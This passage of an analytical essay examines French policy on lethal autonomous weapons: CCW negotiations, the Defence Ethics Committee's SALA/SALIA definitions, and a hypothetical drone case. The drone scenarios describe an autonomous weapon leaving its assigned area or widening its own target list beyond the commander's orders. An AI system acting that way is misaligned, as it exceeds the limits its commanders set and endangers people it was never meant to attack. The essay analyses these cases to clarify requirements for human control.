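| United States | Probably several years of further work, including on how existing law applies |
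| India | Continued deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| Russia | A forum for discussion; it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions |

France was closer to Austria than to Russia on substance, but unlike Austria it signalled in advance that it would settle for less. This fits the pragmatic approach, since a mandate in the CCW needed Russia's consent. However, France also showed Russia that refusing negotiations would have few consequences.

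France had another option under Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. Panama drew attention to a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentioned the article. The campaign's August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), also advised states to consider a procedural alternative if consensus failed. Seventy members would be enough to call a conference, but they could not make Russia or the United States accept the result.

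The review conference opened on 16 November with a procedural dispute when Russia objected to the participation of observers, notably the European Union, and the members had to continue informally. They reached agreement early on 21 November. Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) reported that, as a compromise, countries that had rejected the verb "negotiate" accepted "elaborate". The members would elaborate an international instrument over the next two years. Its legal force would depend on a recommendation from the expert group, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). If the group continues to decide by consensus, Russia will be able to block a recommendation for binding rules.

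Defenders of the French approach can say they predicted this outcome. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but Russia and the United States, which have the technology, opposed it. The American delegation argued that a treaty would leave the field open to adversaries who ignored it (*Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant*, 2026). Parly's ministry had made a similar argument in 2019.

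The same events support the critics on a different point. Russia and the United States were still opposed when France joined the call for negotiations in 2025, so their opposition cannot have prevented France from joining it earlier. The call also did not drive either country out of the talks, since both accepted the expert group's report a year later.

A defender could reply that France had nothing to negotiate from in 2018, and that years of work produced the draft it endorsed in 2025. This is a reasonable defence of the timing, but it doesn't show that a weaker proposal was the way to win over the great powers. In 2017 the United States and Russia opposed discussing even politically binding measures, and nine years later they accepted a text only on condition that it left their legal obligations open. Nobody can know whether earlier French support for a treaty would have changed their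 position, but it might have strengthened the group of states willing to proceed without them.

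## What the French definitions rule out

How far a weapon may modify its own mission was one of the subjects that France still considered unfinished in September 2026. Parly had raised the question in France on 10 January 2020, when she installed the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) and asked it for an opinion on SALA. The committee responded in April 2021 with its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, which defines both the weapons France should refuse and those it may use.

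### SALA and SALIA

The committee defines a SALA as a system programmed to change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the framework that commanders set. Under the definition, the system can also use that programming to decide on an action without the command's assessment of the situation. The committee describes this assessment as the reasoning through which a commander weighs everything that affects the military situation and decides what to do.

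With a SALIA, the commander makes that assessment first and may then assign the system tasks in critical functions, within limits of space and time and under certain conditions. The commander remains responsible for the result. The committee's examples of such tasks include engagement, so a SALIA may attack a target that no person has looked at. A SALIA must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop the command from abandoning its duties to assess the situation and report on it.

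Readers have taken both categories to be stricter than they are. Pribetich described SALIA as weapons that leave the final decision to engage to a human, but the 2021 definition does not require this. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War* presents Parly's remark about Terminator as a decision not to develop killer robots, which it defines in the Pentagon's words as weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Parly's promise and her description of the weapons were both narrower than this.

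Such misreadings give some support to the charge of ambiguity. EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, a report from a Paris school of economic warfare, describes the French doctrine's ambiguity as a deliberate diplomatic resource. It warns that hostile actors could present this ambiguity as double talk, and says France should make the distinction between SALA and SALIA easier to understand.

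In principle P5, the committee called the distinction between a SALIA and a SALA a "différence de nature" (difference in nature) that depends on the human's role in certain critical functions. A SALIA, however sophisticated its software, carries out a mission that a commander has given it, whereas a SALA could extend its mission in ways no commander had considered. The committee argued that this would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that the state must have free use of its armed forces.

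This is a convincing account of who holds authority. But the engineering difference may be small, because two drones could have the same airframe, sensors and software except for one permission to cross a boundary.

### Safeguards, manufacture and research

The committee wrote that a weapon that overstepped its specifications could, in exceptional cases, bring an operational advantage, and that the command might then consider this acceptable. P5 therefore requires technical devices, certification or organisational measures, in addition to proper use by humans, to keep a SALIA from becoming a SALA.

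Several of the committee's twenty-five recommendations put this into practice. Commanders must give every SALIA mission an objective, limits of space and time, and rules of engagement, and the weapon must be unable to depart from them without the chain of command (R6). Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel it (R5). Commanders must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation (R7), and one SALIA must not be able to send another on a mission beyond the original framework without commanders' approval (R8).

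R17 calls for mechanisms that guarantee human control, including emergency deactivation where appropriate. The committee's suggestions included a recall order, constant communication with the weapon, and self-destruction if the link to command fails.

Defenders can fairly say that these rules limit how weapons are designed as well as how they are used. An engineer who followed R6 could not install a mode that lets a drone leave its area to pursue a target, even for emergencies. But the opinion is advisory, and R17 lets the ministry decide when a deactivation device is appropriate.

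The committee also wanted France to refuse more than Parly did. Principle P3 rejects the manufacture and export of SALA as well as their use, so French companies could not sell abroad a weapon that French forces had renounced. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) quotes a passage from May 2021 in which Parly restated her policy without mentioning manufacture or export.

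Research would continue under principle P4. The committee wanted France to keep up with the science and to be able to defend itself if an enemy state or terrorist group used SALA, which it thought "not improbable". It saw a risk that this research might gradually lead to weapons beyond human control, and asked for ethical and legal supervision. But it did not say when a prototype built to test French defences would count as manufacture.

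### A drone over 100 square kilometres

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for 30 minutes and attack any armoured vehicles it finds, without anyone approving the individual strikes. The commander has studied the situation and believes that enemy tanks are there and that civilians have left.

The drone is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition that the Red Cross and the campaigners use, both here and in every variation below. Under the French definitions, its classification depends on what it does with its orders.

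| What the drone does | Parly's 2019 description | The committee's 2021 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the area and attacks armoured vehicles | Not a SALA | SALIA, if it has the safeguards |
| Follows a tank out of the area because its software allows pursuit | SALA, if nobody supervises it | SALA |
| Asks to leave the area, and a commander approves a new framework | Not a SALA | SALIA |
| Learns to recognise tanks under camouflage nets | Not a SALA | SALIA, subject to conditions on learning |
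| Learns to attack supply trucks as well, because its software allows new target types | SALA, if nobody supervises it | SALA |

The original drone could also fit neither of the committee's categories. With fixed rules but no safeguards, it could not change its framework as a SALA does, and it would not meet the requirements for a SALIA. The committee's recommendations would count against using such a weapon, but Parly's pledge would not rule it out.

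The limits could also be very wide. If the commander enlarged the area to 100 km by 100 km and extended the mission to a week, the drone would search a hundred times the area for 336 times as long. It would still be limited in space and time, and the committee set no maximum for either. A critic could object that the commander's assessment would be out of date long before the week ended. That objection follows from the committee's reasoning, but the definition sets no limit on how old an assessment can be.

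If the drone's software allows it to pursue a tank out of its area, it is a SALA. If jamming makes it drift out, its safeguards have failed, but it is a defective SALIA because nobody programmed it to exceed its orders.

French diplomats had used a narrower test in Geneva in August 2019. They reserved the term SALA for systems that could both define or alter their mission without human approval and use lethal force without any human control or supervision. The drone would fall outside that definition if an operator watched the pursuit and could call it off. It would arguably still be a SALA under the committee's definition, since watching a screen is not the same as a commander assessing the situation.

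Weapons that learn are harder to classify. The committee accepted that SALIA may carry machine-learning software that can change their rules during a mission, so a rule change makes a weapon a SALA only if it takes the weapon beyond the commander's framework. A drone would go beyond that framework if it added trucks to the targets its commander chose, but not if it learned to see those targets through camouflage.

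In one intermediate case, the drone's software might gradually widen its category of armoured vehicles until it included bulldozers. The wording of its orders would stay the same, but the drone would attack things the commander never meant it to attack.

The committee warned that uncontrolled learning could cause unexpected behaviour outside the planned framework. It preferred additional learning to take place outside missions, so that people could check the data and how the system was changing. Yet in R9 it asked only that the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission be defined. A ban on such learning in critical functions would have set a firmer limit, but would also have made the drone easier to deceive with new camouflage.

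### Whether France gave up anything it wanted

Parly said that SALA had no operational interest, and Jeangène Vilmer expects that they will never exist. If both are right, France gave up very little by making the pledge. Jeangène Vilmer raised this objection himself, asking whether France had defined SALA as "something nobody ever wanted" and so legitimised the more realistic category of SALIA. He called the concern legitimate. As a committee member, he replied that the committee had meant to add intellectual rigour, and that a SALIA's legitimacy still depends on several criteria.

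His reply is a better defence of the committee's intentions than of the effect of its definitions. He wrote that several existing weapons could count as SALIA, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2. These are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target or an operator assigns one. A loitering munition that chose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon under the broad definition, but the French pledge would not rule it out.

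In *Deus ex machina*, de Rochegonde (2022) of the French research institute Ifri argued that only weapons with humans entirely outside the decision loop should be called autonomous. She thought developing such weapons was neither desired nor possible at the time. She also wanted France to become the best "fast follower" behind the United States, China and Russia in adding autonomous functions to its weapons, an aim the pledge does little to hinder.

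The committee was less certain than Parly that nobody would want a SALA. It considered such machines conceivable in the medium term, and its remark about the advantage of overstepping orders explains why an army might want one. The drone that pursues a tank is a plausible example. It needs only permission to continue an attack outside its area when it cannot reach its commander, not general intelligence.

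The committee's definition therefore rules out weapons that extend their own orders. Such weapons could be useful to an army, but France can easily do without them, because a commander who expects a pursuit can set a larger area before launch. France could still keep weapons that act on very broad orders.

Some earlier definitions are easier to criticise as empty because they describe a system that can modify its own programming. Some experts consider this a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed that ability. The committee agreed that humans write all of a machine's rules, including any that let it depart from its other rules. Its own definition largely avoids the problem by comparing what the weapon can do with what the commander authorised.

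Defenders also argue that critics confuse autonomy with automation. Jeangène Vilmer explained that an automated system always reacts in the same way to the same stimulus, while an autonomous one can learn and adjust in a changing environment. In the committee's view, a sea mine that detects a warship and explodes is too simple to be a SALIA. De Rochegonde said that a machine that travels from one point to another is automated, but becomes autonomous when it can get round an obstacle and find its way again.

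The distinction is useful to engineers, but it does not establish whether a person or the machine decides to kill. De Rochegonde described the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot, as highly automated because it cannot move by itself or adapt to a new environment. She added that it can identify targets and decide to open fire, although nobody has used it that way. In that mode it would be an autonomous weapon under the broad definition, even if engineers called it highly automated.

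The boundary is also unclear for weapons already in service. Jeangène Vilmer classed some air defences as merely automated. But in discussing the problems of responsibility that SALIA raise, the committee included Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships without human intervention once a crew has activated it. De Rochegonde's view that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum fits these cases better than a sharp division.

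If the category France refuses is so small, what it will do with everything outside that category matters more. FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, similarly argued that the debate concentrates too much on SALA and should pay more attention to other systems and to the respective roles of humans and technology in the decision chain.

### How much control is sufficient

Parly said those other systems needed "sufficient" human control, but she had not defined it, and each possible meaning would require a different weapon. In the drone case, a commander might satisfy her by limiting the area and time in which the drone operates. She might also have meant that an operator must watch the drone and be able to stop it, or even approve each attack, as Macron's remark about the "go or no-go decision" suggests.

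The campaigners' standard of "meaningful" human control is no more precise as a phrase. But they apply it to the critical functions and, in the French members' version, to individual attacks. A designer therefore at least knows where the human must be involved, though not how much time or information the operator needs.

In 2021, the committee accepted that a soldier might supervise a weapon's broad objectives without directly controlling its combat actions. The soldier would then need enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system was about to do and intervene if necessary. The committee also warned that people may trust a machine blindly or lose the ability to take over, so they cannot be the last resort in every situation.

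These conditions rule out some forms of nominal supervision. An operator with forty drones on one screen might have the authority to stop any of them and still be unable to follow what each was doing. But the committee left the command to decide the level of control for each weapon and context.

The committee kept this approach in its later opinion on military AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), which contains no new definition of SALA or SALIA. It called it a complex problem to determine what human control is "necessary and sufficient" without losing the benefits of the technology. The answer depends on the operator's fatigue, stress and skill, the transparency of the system, and how complex and changeable the environment is.

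Principle 8 of that opinion ties human decisions to the context, and recommendation 6 calls for systems that let commanders vary the level of automation. The committee wanted research programmes to remain free of prior prohibitions, reasoning that French forces must know what devices an enemy might use, even if ethics prevented them from using the same devices.

A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the operator of a drone over a town may have several minutes to examine a target. But a flexible standard can still include limits, such as a maximum time without contact or a maximum number of weapons per operator, and neither opinion contains such figures.

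In parliament on 17 December 2025, José Gonzalez, a deputy from the Rassemblement national, asked the committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, whether it had identified cognitive red lines beyond which a human no longer controls the decision. Pêcheur did not name any, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025). He said that AI technologies, like autonomous weapons, must never exceed the framework for which people had programmed them. He added that human responsibility required strict subordination to the command's assessment and a duty to report, and could not be a mere "red button" because the pace of operations would not always allow it.

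Pêcheur's answer is consistent with the 2021 definitions and clarifies what they mean in practice. In the drone case, the only human control France could always count on would be the commander's decision before launch and the report afterwards. A second EGE report, *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, recommends that every SALIA keep a traceable record of its decisions so that investigators can reconstruct any suspected violation of the law. Such a record would help establish who was responsible for a wrongful strike, but it would not enable anyone to stop it.
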